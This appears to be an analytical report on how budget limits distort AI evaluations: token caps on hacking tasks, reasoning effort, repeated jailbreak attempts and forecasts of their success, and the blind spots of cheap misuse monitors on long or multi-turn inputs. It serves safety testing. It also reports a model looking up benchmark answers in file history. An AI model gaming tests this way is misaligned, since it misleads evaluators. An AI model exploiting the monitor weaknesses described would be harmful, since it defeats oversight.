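On hacking tasks, a small token budget appears to hide how fast models are improving as well as how capable they are. AISI measures progress by an 80% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best current models in its analysis, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. That difference would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

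This is probably because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed on 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, and found that the two rose together. By its rough figures, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week of work billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with a limit of 2.5 million would miss a model's ability to carry out that attack, even after a thousand runs.

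### When the limit isn't the cause

An agent that runs out of tokens may not have been close to a solution. For *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government testers from several countries ran two unnamed open models on two hacking benchmarks, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. On the harder benchmark, Cybench, Model E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed runs. Model F reached it in only 19%, because it usually gave up long before.

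Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens hardly changed Model E's success rate on Cybench, which suggests that the limit wasn't hiding much of its ability. On both benchmarks, extra tokens had stopped making much difference before 1 million. A possible reason, judging by the logs, is that Model E repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next in 55% of its runs, compared with 4% for Model F. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) reports a similar result. Of 60 runs in which an agent had to build a cheap tool that could replace a language model, 21 stopped at a limit of 5 million tokens. Repeating those runs with overruns allowed reduced the total number of tools that did worse than the language model from 48 to 47.

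The share of runs that reach a limit is a poor measure of how much ability the limit hides. Testers learn more by raising the limit and checking whether the score changes. But a higher limit won't show what an agent that gives up early, like Model F, could have done if it had kept trying.

The same benchmark can give a different result for a stronger model. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested DeepSeek v4 Flash on a hard version of Cybench with a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt. The model solved 86.4% of the challenges, but 76.1% when only solutions from those runs that cost $0.80 or less were counted. On defensive work, in which the agent investigates a past break-in from security logs, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. A tester who compared the two skills under a tight limit could therefore underrate this model's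 ability to attack while measuring its ability to defend about right.

### More reasoning can also lower a score

Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much text the model writes to itself before it acts. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues compared low or no reasoning with high reasoning in 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. This is evidence against the idea that more computation always reveals more ability, but the 21 cases include ties, the models date from 2025, and "high" meant only 4,096 tokens for the Anthropic models. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the leaderboard ran each combination only once, so chance may explain some of the losses.

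The finding is compatible with the idea that stopping a run early can only understate a model's ability. If the agent doesn't know about the token limit, raising it only lets the run continue, whereas a higher effort setting changes the agent's behaviour from the first step. Higher effort can even make an agent use up its limit without finishing the task. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on computer tasks with a limit of 20 steps. Higher effort improved five of them, made no clear difference to four and harmed one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose success rate fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. It got stuck in repetitive reasoning that used up its steps, and 92% of its failed runs ended at the limit.

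Newer results mostly favour higher effort, with exceptions. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), Sun, Kwon and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks and found that more effort often solved more tasks in total but failed some that lower effort had solved. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on TerminalBench, it gained five tasks and lost eight, falling from 76 to 73 out of 89. In a separate experiment with repeated runs, such losses were about as common as expected by chance. *CoworkerBench* (2026) found that more effort helped two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on office tasks. In *LOLPlay* (2026), where models play a video game in real time, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 36 tasks at low effort and six at high effort. This may be because the game continues while the model reasons, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of delay.

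Sun and colleagues also found that extra effort can inflate a score. The usual version of SWE-Bench Pro leaves the correct repair in the project's file history. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up in 16% of tasks at low effort and in 75% at extra-high effort. When the researchers deleted the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Testers who allow more effort therefore also need to check that the agent is solving the task rather than looking up the answer.

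### What a single attempt leaves out

Many testers save money by running each task once, but a single pass or fail per task can't show how consistent the model is. If one agent always solves half of the tasks and never the rest, and another has a 50% chance on every task, both score about 50% on a single run. Over five runs, the first agent solves the same 50% of tasks every time, while the second solves about 97% of tasks at least once but only about 3% every time.

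Real agents fall in between. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. They estimated that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five tries, but only 15.5% on all five. Overall scores also varied between runs by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent, which is enough to hide a modest improvement or make one appear where there is none. In the international exercise, Seah and colleagues found that Model E had both successes and failures among ten attempts on 49% of the easier benchmark's tasks, and Model F on 57%.

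Which of these figures matters depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A company that wants to rely on an agent needs to know how often it succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task. For a dangerous ability, one success in five attempts may be enough, since an attacker who can see whether an attack worked can try again.

Feedback on whether an answer was correct also helps the model itself. McFadyen and colleagues gave models this feedback after each answer in half of the runs. With feedback, repeated answers on Humanity's Last Exam raised the score by 25.2 points over the first answer, compared with 9.3 points without it. The effect of feedback was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro (16.0 points with it, 12.7 without) and not statistically significant on the other three benchmarks. The researchers consider such feedback most realistic when it comes from the outside world, for example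 when a program runs or crashes.

Many short attempts can't always replace one long one. On Humanity's Last Exam, dividing the full token budget among ten runs raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the same division raised it only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. With smaller total budgets, one long run did better on FrontierMath. A tester who shortens each attempt to fit in more of them may therefore miss a model's ability to solve the hardest tasks.

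### Expensive abilities soon become cheap

A low token limit may hide abilities that matter, even if few people will spend 50 million tokens on one task. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) writes that models do better the more their users spend on running them, but that the price of any given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year on the benchmarks he cites. He says thorough testing may cost millions of dollars a year, and that without it people will find it hard to foresee abilities that many users will soon be able to afford.

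The price data come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions, for example, fell by a factor of 40 each year. The most expensive runs in AISI's hacking tests cost just under $60. At that rate, the same run would cost about $1.50 a year later, and even at the slowest rate in Epoch's data it would cost less than $7.

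Those rates describe the price of tokens from models that reach a given benchmark score, so they may not carry over to long agent runs. Epoch AI also cautions that the fastest falls are recent and may not last. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, expects gains that depend on longer reasoning to add a lasting cost to every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues instead that these costs can be significant at first but don't persist once cheaper ways to reach the same ability appear. McFadyen and colleagues lend this view some support with their finding that newer models often need fewer tokens for the same task.

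Cottier's argument holds even if prices fall only threefold a year, because a $60 run would then cost less than $7 after two years. If a developer sets the limit at what an ordinary user would pay today, the model may still be in use, or its weights publicly available, when ordinary users can afford to go far beyond that limit.

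## What does a short red-teaming campaign miss?

The usual way to save money on red-teaming is to stop sooner. Testers then try each harmful request fewer times, and miss failures that appear only once in hundreds of tries. They also try fewer kinds of request, and may never test a whole language or a long conversation. Statistical methods can estimate some of what more attempts would have shown, but they can't estimate how the model behaves in a kind of use that nobody tested.

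*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. A test can miss a failure because real users send different queries from the testers, or simply because they send far more. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while a widely used model handles billions a day.

### Success after many attempts

A system fails when a harmful request gets through, meaning that the system gives help it should have refused. Let p be the chance that a particular request gets through on one attempt. If attempts are independent, the system holds out against N of them with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The share of requests that get through at least once in N attempts is therefore, on average,

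1 − E[(1 − p)ᴺ]

where E is the average over all the requests. This figure depends on how p varies between requests as well as on its average.

Suppose two systems both fail on 1% of single attempts. On System A, every request has a 1% chance of getting through on each attempt. The chance that a request is blocked 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so about 63% of requests get through within 100 attempts. On System B, one request in 100 always gets through and the others never do, so the share that gets through stays at 1% however many times each request is tried.

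A campaign that tries each of 1,000 requests once will find about ten failures on either system, so its results can't distinguish the two. Retrying only those ten requests would take just ten more queries per system. All ten would get past System B again, and probably none would get past System A.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this contrast in real models. The study sampled repeated answers from two Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% under most settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Someone who tested each request once would have seen little difference between most settings.

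### Forecasting from a small campaign

Measuring the success rate after 1,000 attempts at each of 159 requests takes 159,000 attempts. An evaluator can instead make only 100 attempts at each request and use the observed rate as p in the formula. But a request that never got through in those 100 attempts then has p = 0, so its forecast success rate is zero however many attempts are made. The overall forecast will therefore usually be too low.

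Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by assuming that the values of p follow a beta distribution. This is a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, and two numbers, α and β, fix the shape. A program counts how often each request got through and finds the α and β that make all the counts together most likely. A request with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as evidence that its p is small, which is weaker than assuming it is zero. For large N, the forecast success rate is approximately

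1 − C · N^(−α)

where C depends on α and β. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of requests that still hold out by 10^α. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, for example, a system fails on 9% of single attempts, but 74% of requests get through within 100 attempts and 89% within 1,000.

Feng and colleagues mostly used a variant that starts from the success rate measured after n attempts and uses only α to extend it:

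1 − (1 − measured rate) · (n/N)^α

The test of the beta method covered 159 harmful requests, two models, three ways of generating attempts and two automated judges (programs that decide whether an answer is harmful). Using 100 attempts per request, the method's forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The simple method's were off by 12.04 points, and its average forecast was not too high in any of the 12 combinations of model, generation method and judge. With only 80 of the requests, the beta method's error rose to 2.1 points.

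The same fit can estimate how many attempts an attacker needs for a 95% success rate. In the most accurate of the three published cases, Feng and colleagues predicted 466 attempts and the true number was 484. In the other two, they predicted 382 when the true number was 320, and 197 when it was 223.

These results are good, but the extrapolation is fairly modest. The campaigns behind them used 200 attempts per request, or about 32,000 in total, and 484 is only 2.4 times 200. The prediction of 197 is below 200, so the campaigns it was based on had already reached about 95% and there was almost nothing left to forecast.

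Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) support the general approach in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They fitted beta distributions to small samples from sets of 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, and their estimates were closer to the true rates than those of older methods. They explain that results over many attempts depend almost entirely on the requests least likely to get through. Measuring whether a request gets through 25% or 75% of the time adds almost nothing, since it will get through within a few attempts either way. Their program therefore makes its next attempt on one of the requests that have got through least often so far.

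Jones and colleagues forecast over a longer range, using 900 queries to predict results for 90,000. For most of their tests, they measured the probability that the model assigned to a harmful output, which is more informative than a pass or fail. They then fitted a line to the results for the ten most dangerous queries and extended it to predict the worst query in the larger set. In tests of dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a risk of one in 100 from one in 100,000, but not to show whether a system meets a strict limit.

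### When the forecast breaks

Under the beta distribution, every request has some chance of getting through, so the forecast success rate always climbs towards 100%. But some requests may never get through, for instance because a filter blocks them every time. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests can never get through, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π.

A short campaign measures π poorly, though. A request with a one-in-1,000 chance of getting through on each attempt will fail 100 times in a row about 90% of the time, so it usually looks the same as one that can never get through. Over 10,000 attempts, it will almost certainly get through at least once.

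*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) ran into this problem with real data. Many requests never got through in 100 attempts, while others got through nearly every time. A single beta distribution did not fit, even after the researchers added a separate group of requests with zero chance of getting through. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) combines several beta distributions, which can describe such distinct groups. But even with a more flexible curve, any estimate below the smallest chance the campaign could detect is still a guess.

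The forecasts also assume that attempts are independent and that each request's chance of success stays fixed. Kazdan and colleagues point out that this excludes attackers who adapt to earlier answers. Such attackers may need far fewer attempts than forecast.

The judge's errors also add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly calls 1% of safe answers harmful, independently each time, a perfectly safe system will appear to fail on 63% of requests within 100 attempts. The beta method would fit these false alarms very well and forecast more of them. People can prevent this by checking the flagged answers, which are few if the system is fairly safe.

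### What a clean test proves

Testers often find no failures at all, and the rule of three shows how much that proves. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean test satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If testers see no failures in n attempts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore about 1% after 300 attempts without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000. A bound of 0.1% still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million similar requests. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million attempts without a failure.

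The rule applies only to independent draws, and repeated attempts at the same request may not be independent. Suppose the 300 attempts were 100 tries at each of three requests. If the system resembles System A, they are as informative as 300 separate requests. If it resembles System B, repeating a request adds no information, so the testers have effectively made only three draws. Three draws with no successful attack show, with 95% confidence, only that no more than 63% of requests get through.

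The bound also covers only the conditions the testers sampled. Suppose all 300 attempts were in English, and 5% of real use is in another language in which the system always fails. The test would still find no failures, and the 1% bound would still be right for English, but the failure rate across all use could be nearly 6%. Another 3,000 attempts in English would lower the bound without revealing the problem.

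A random sample of 300 real requests would include about 15 in that language and would expose such a complete failure at once. It would be much less useful for detecting a partial failure, because 15 attempts without a failure only give an upper bound of about 20% on the failure rate in that language. A tester who needs a tighter bound has to set aside attempts for that language.

### Longer conversations

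Many tests of harmful behaviour send a single message and score the response. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) measured what this can miss in agents. On 44 harmful tasks, each in four wordings, it compared the original single message with an automated tester that pursued the same aim over several turns. The score is the share of a task's harmful steps that the agent carried out, according to human-written checks for each task. The tester had up to ten tries per task, each with up to ten turns, and the best try counted.

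| Model | Single message | Several turns, up to 5 tries | Several turns, up to 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1% | 67.8% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% | 57.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9% | 47.6% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3% | 29.7% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0% | 28.0% | 32.3% |

With ten tries, the scores were between 11% and 107% higher than with a single message. The order of the models also changed: Gemini 3 Flash looked the least safe in the single-message test but only third least safe in the ten-try test. Its 5-point gain is smaller than the margins of error, which are about 6 points, but the gains for Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-V3.2 are far too large to be chance.

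Longer test conversations don't always reveal more failures. Talokar and colleagues also ran an existing multi-turn tester designed for chatbots, and it scored lower than the single message on all five models. Anyone who relied on that tester would have concluded that these agents become safer as a conversation goes on.

The table compares the best of up to ten multi-turn tries with a single-message test that apparently had only one, so some of the gain may come from the extra tries rather than the extra turns. All five scores rose between five and ten tries, so the number of tries matters. A fairer comparison would also give the single-message test ten tries.

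### When two success rates are comparable

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, success rates can be compared only if they describe quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

The paper illustrates a failure of the first condition with a published claim that one testing method was much more effective than another, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% came from choosing the best of 392 answers to each request, and the 31% from a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of getting through on each attempt has a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 392 attempts, so the gap doesn't show that the first method is better.

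The rule for counting successes can reverse a ranking. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request only if every attempt at it succeeds, to measure how reliable an attack is. After 100 attempts per request, System A would score almost zero under that rule and System B 1%. Under the more common rule, which requires only one success, they would score 63% and 1%.

The second condition fails when a judge makes different errors on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On one system, the judge mostly errs by calling safe answers harmful, which gives a measured failure rate of 60%. On the other, it more often misses harmful answers, which gives a rate of 46%. More attempts would only make this false difference look more certain.

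The test requests can also be unsuitable. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that another study had used as examples of banned political activity. They found that answering one would clearly break the developer's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such a set is weak evidence about safety.

### Other languages

Talokar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots were easier to misuse in languages with less training text. To see whether this also holds for agents, they tested three of their five agents in six languages besides English. They measured the difference with a hazard ratio, which is the chance that the next try succeeds after all earlier ones have failed, divided by the same chance in English. A ratio of 2 means that each further try is about twice as likely to succeed as in English.

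There was no general rise in languages with less training text:

- Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu. For Urdu, the 95% interval for the ratio ran from 1.18 to 2.08.
- Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu. The interval for Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74.
- GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language, but the intervals were wide. The one for Hindi ran from 0.98 to 1.95, so misuse could be almost twice as easy as in English.

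Five of the 18 comparisons showed a clear difference, while chance alone would produce about one. A tester can't correct English-only results with one standard multiplier, because the direction of the difference depends on the model. An English-only campaign would have made Gemini 3 Flash look safer than it is for speakers of three of the six languages.

Qwen3-Next's lower figures seem to be mainly due to the agent using its tools imperfectly in those languages, according to Talokar and colleagues. It carried out harmful steps without achieving the attacker's aim, so the lower figures aren't necessarily reassuring. A later version that uses the tools better might lose this accidental protection.

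### Less time before a release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said staff and outside groups had recently had just days to assess new models. TechBriefly's *openai rushes ai testing raises safety concerns* (2025) adds that GPT-4's testers had six months and found concerning abilities only after two months. Some sources expected testers to have less than a week for the new o3 model.

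OpenAI disputed the implication. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are."

If discoveries like those in the GPT-4 account come at random, once every two months on average, one week of the same work has about an 11% chance of producing one. But this estimate rests on a single recollection from unnamed sources, and testers may now do far more in a week than they could then. An automated search like the one OpenAI later ran on GPT-5.6 can use many chips at once to do years of single-chip work in days. These reports don't identify a specific failure that a longer test of o3 would have caught.

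Some failures may take calendar time to find, however much computing power is available. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) argues that more capable models have problems that are harder to bring out quickly, such as those involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents. It proposes a law requiring developers to file a fingerprint of each covered version of a model with an auditor, then wait at least 10 days, and perhaps eventually 90, before using that version internally for anything but safety testing. The auditor could allow an exception in an emergency.

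The proposal is one person's opinion and includes no data on how many more failures a longer wait would reveal. A 90-day minimum would stop a developer from releasing a model after a few days of tests, but testers could still spend the whole period sending single messages in English.

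## What do cheaper monitors miss?

Testers can't try everything before release, so developers also monitor AI systems in use. Having a capable language model read all the traffic is expensive, and the cheapest alternatives cost thousands of times less. Some of these are about as accurate as a language model on familiar kinds of input, but they do much worse on kinds that were rare or missing in their training. If a developer sets them to raise very few alarms, they miss the least obvious cases first.

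### From probes to people

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the text if the total is high enough. The monitored model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an open model with 27 billion parameters. A linear probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

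A probe works only on the model it was built for and picks up only the distinctions in its training examples. It also depends on what that model represents. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, points out that these probes can be only as accurate as the model's own belief. If a model writes dangerous code without representing it as dangerous, such a probe may find nothing.

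A small classifier costs more. It is a separate language model trained to label text as harmful or harmless. It has no access to the monitored model's activations, and it probably has less general knowledge to help it interpret unusual requests. Developers can also copy the monitored model and retrain only its last layer, so the copy shares nearly all of its computation with the original.

A full language model needs no special training. The developer gives it the text and a description of what to look for, and it writes a verdict. It sees only what the developer passes to it, and that choice affects the cost as well as the accuracy. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), the cost of monitoring one conversation is

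(price per token read × tokens read) + (price per token written × tokens written)

added up over every time the monitor runs. Suppose a conversation has 100 messages of 500 tokens each. A monitor that looks at each message once, on its own, reads 50,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole conversation after every message reads about 2.5 million. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, so the difference in price is smaller than fifty-fold, but it still tempts developers to show the monitor single messages. The monitor then can't recognise harm that only becomes clear from several messages together.

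Even human review, the most expensive option, is imperfect. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), physicists looked for the first false step in solutions written by AI models. In a pilot, pairs of reviewers agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step it was in. In the main study, physicists labelled only 174 of the 237 solutions because resources were limited.

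### Reusing the model's own computation

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared cheap monitors. They trained each one on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which tried to obtain information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 reworked versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts from earlier red-teaming.

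They tried three linear probes. One averages the activations over the whole prompt. Another scores each token and keeps a running average, in which the newest token counts for half:

average after token t = 0.5 × score of token t + 0.5 × average after token t − 1

The prompt's score is the highest value that this average reaches. The third probe adds a question after the prompt, asking whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, and reads the activations there. The researchers compared these probes with a copy of the model with one retrained layer, and with separate classifiers costing 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much as the main model.

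They measured accuracy as the area under a curve plotting the share of harmful prompts caught against the share of harmless prompts flagged. They used only false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. This suits a monitor that must rarely interrupt ordinary users.

The copy with one retrained layer was about as accurate as the 25% classifier. The running-average probe and the probe with the added question fell between the 2% and 9% classifiers in accuracy. The probe that averaged over the whole prompt was less accurate than the smallest classifier.

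The researchers then used the cheap monitors as the first part of a two-stage screen, with a classifier the size of the main model to check whatever they passed on. If f is the share of harmless prompts passed on, then

total cost = cost of cheap monitor + f × cost of expensive monitor

This formula leaves out harmful prompts because they make up very little of real traffic. The best screens cost less than a tenth as much as the expensive classifier alone, with no significant loss of accuracy.

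The costs of 0.1% for the running-average probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer are illustrative assumptions, because Anthropic kept the details of its largest model confidential. The probe's exact cost hardly matters. If the probe sends 5% of prompts to the full classifier, the two together cost 5.1% as much as running the full classifier on every prompt, and a probe ten times as expensive would raise that only to 6%. The assumption matters more for the retrained layer, whose cost could be nearly half of the total.

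The monitors in this study checked only the prompt, so they couldn't detect a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. The red-teamers had been attacking other systems and knew nothing about these monitors. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the probes might do relatively worse against people who target them directly.

### Long inputs and long conversations

Google DeepMind's Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained them mostly on short prompts, because long ones need far more memory and computing power. They then measured how many attacks each monitor missed when the inputs were longer or the conversation had several turns. In this table, the last three columns are misses or false alarms on inputs unlike most of the training data:

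| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 27.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

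All five monitors look similar on short attacks. A developer who tested them only on short prompts wouldn't learn that the linear probe misses nearly every long attack. Flash Lite, a small language model, also misses more than half of the long attacks, so this weakness isn't limited to probes.

The linear probe fails because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose a harmful passage has 100 tokens that each score +10, and every harmless token scores −1. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the average is +1.2, and a probe that flags anything above zero catches it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The attention probe gives more weight to suspicious tokens, but hundreds of thousands of small weights can still outweigh a few large ones.

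The redesigned probe computes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so harmless text elsewhere in the input no longer dilutes the signal. But a longer input has more chances to produce one high score by accident, so keeping the highest score can cause the probe to flag harmless inputs. One probe of this general type missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. The attention probe also worked when trained on long inputs, missing 1.3% of attacks and flagging 1.2% of harmless inputs, but this made training 22 times as expensive.

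The redesign helped less with multi-turn conversations, where the probe still missed about twice as many attacks as Flash. This may be partly because the training data contained 1,928 short attacks and only 41 multi-turn ones. The redesigned probe missed 42% of attacks produced by an automated red-teaming program, while Flash missed 21%.

Other changes in the data can also make probes perform worse. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested probes that detect high-stakes conversations. On data similar to their training data, the probes scored between 0.885 and 0.996, where 1 is perfect. On an unfamiliar dataset, every probe's score fell by 0.20 to 0.28. An earlier probe on a much larger model scored about 0.96 on that dataset, so the drop may be smaller for large models.

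Kramár and colleagues also combined all the errors into one weighted figure, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash had an error of 2.04%, the redesigned probe 2.64% and Flash Lite 3.71%. The redesigned probe therefore beat only Flash Lite, although the paper describes its probes as better than language models. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. The weighted figure can hide a large blind spot. The attention probe's error was 3.53%, slightly lower than Flash Lite's, although it missed 88% of long attacks.

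### Which cases a strict threshold loses

Most monitors produce a score, and the developer chooses how high it must be to raise an alarm. Because harmful conversations are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones raises about 10,090 alarms per million conversations, of which 90 are real. Developers therefore set high thresholds.

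A higher threshold doesn't remove harmful cases evenly. Suppose scores for harmless conversations follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Obvious misuse has an average score of 4 and subtle misuse an average of 2, with the same spread. The shares caught are then:

| Harmless conversations flagged | Obvious misuse caught | Subtle misuse caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 64% |
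| 1% | 95% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 14% |

Tightening the setting from 5% to 0.1% lowers detection by 17 percentage points for obvious cases and 50 for subtle ones. A developer who tests the strict setting mainly on obvious misuse will see mostly the smaller drop and find it acceptable.

Kramár and colleagues at first gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight used in their main results, then raised it because the probes missed too many. Under the original weights, the redesigned probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts, compared with 0.7% in the main results, but it missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%, 39% of attacks over several turns instead of 26%, and 10% of long attacks instead of 3%. Another probe, designed by an automated search, missed 30% of long attacks under the original weights instead of 5%. The researchers trained 100 copies of each probe and kept the one with the lowest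 weighted error, so changing the weights may have changed which copy they kept as well as its threshold.

Limiting a monitor's false alarms more strictly can make it miss more harmful conversations in real traffic than in test data. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The researchers set the probe's threshold so that it flagged at most 5%, or at most 1%, of harmless conversations in a validation set. At the 5% setting, the probe caught 97.8% of harmful conversations from the company's synthetic test campaign and 92.5% of those from deployment data. At the 1% setting, it caught 92.1% of the synthetic ones and 72.7% of those from deployment. Someone who tested the 1% setting only on synthetic conversations would expect the probe to miss about one harmful conversation in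 13, but it missed more than one in four in the deployment data.

### The ceiling of a two-stage screen

In the simplest two-stage screen, a cheap monitor reads everything and an expensive one reads only what the cheap one passes on. The screen catches a harmful case only if both flag it. Let r₁ be the share of harmful cases that the cheap monitor passes on, and r₂ the share of those that the expensive monitor then flags. The recall of the whole screen is

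r₁ × r₂

When a cheap monitor selects which cases an expensive monitor checks, the screen can't catch harmful cases that the cheap monitor doesn't forward. If the cheap monitor forwards 90% of harmful cases and the expensive one flags 95% of those, the screen catches 85.5%. A perfect expensive monitor would raise this only to 90%.

The ceiling on detection applies separately to each kind of harm. At the threshold in DeepMind's tests, the attention probe would pass only 12% of long attacks on to Flash, so the two together would catch at most 12%, compared with 94% for Flash alone.

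Developers can raise the ceiling by sending more conversations to the expensive monitor, because an unnecessary second look does much less harm than a wrongful refusal. With the bell curves above, sending 5% of harmless conversations gives a ceiling of 64% for subtle misuse. Sending 20% raises it to 88%, but the expensive monitor then costs four times as much to run.

Kramár and colleagues used a slightly different screen. Their probe clears low-scoring inputs, flags high-scoring ones itself, and passes on only the uncertain cases. A harmful input that scores below the lower threshold still never reaches the language model, so this screen also limits how many harmful inputs can be caught. With Flash as the expensive monitor, the screen had a lower error than either Flash or the probe alone, but the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped. The size of the saving is also unclear. The paper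 gives different figures for the share of inputs passed on, 8% in one place and about 3% in another, and also states that the screen could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. If inputs cost about the same to check, those figures mean costs fall by a factor of roughly 12, 33 or 50.

Anthropic tested a similar screen on production traffic for a month. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a version for Claude Sonnet 4.5, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a small language model. The system then combines both scores to decide those cases. In the trial, it would have refused 0.05% of queries. It cost about a fortieth as much as having a single classifier read every exchange.

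The cheaper two-stage system still checks questions and answers together, even though this is expensive. An older Anthropic system checked them separately, so its answer classifier could miss harmful answers that look harmless without the question. Giving one classifier both the question and the answer cost 50% more, but red-teamers found serious weaknesses about half as often (2 in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000).

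Red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report this as the lowest rate of any system they tested. However, one weakness in 198,000 attempts and two in 226,000 are too few to show which system is safer. At the older system's rate, the red-teamers would have found about four on average, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Still, the results are good evidence that the large saving didn't make the system easy to break.

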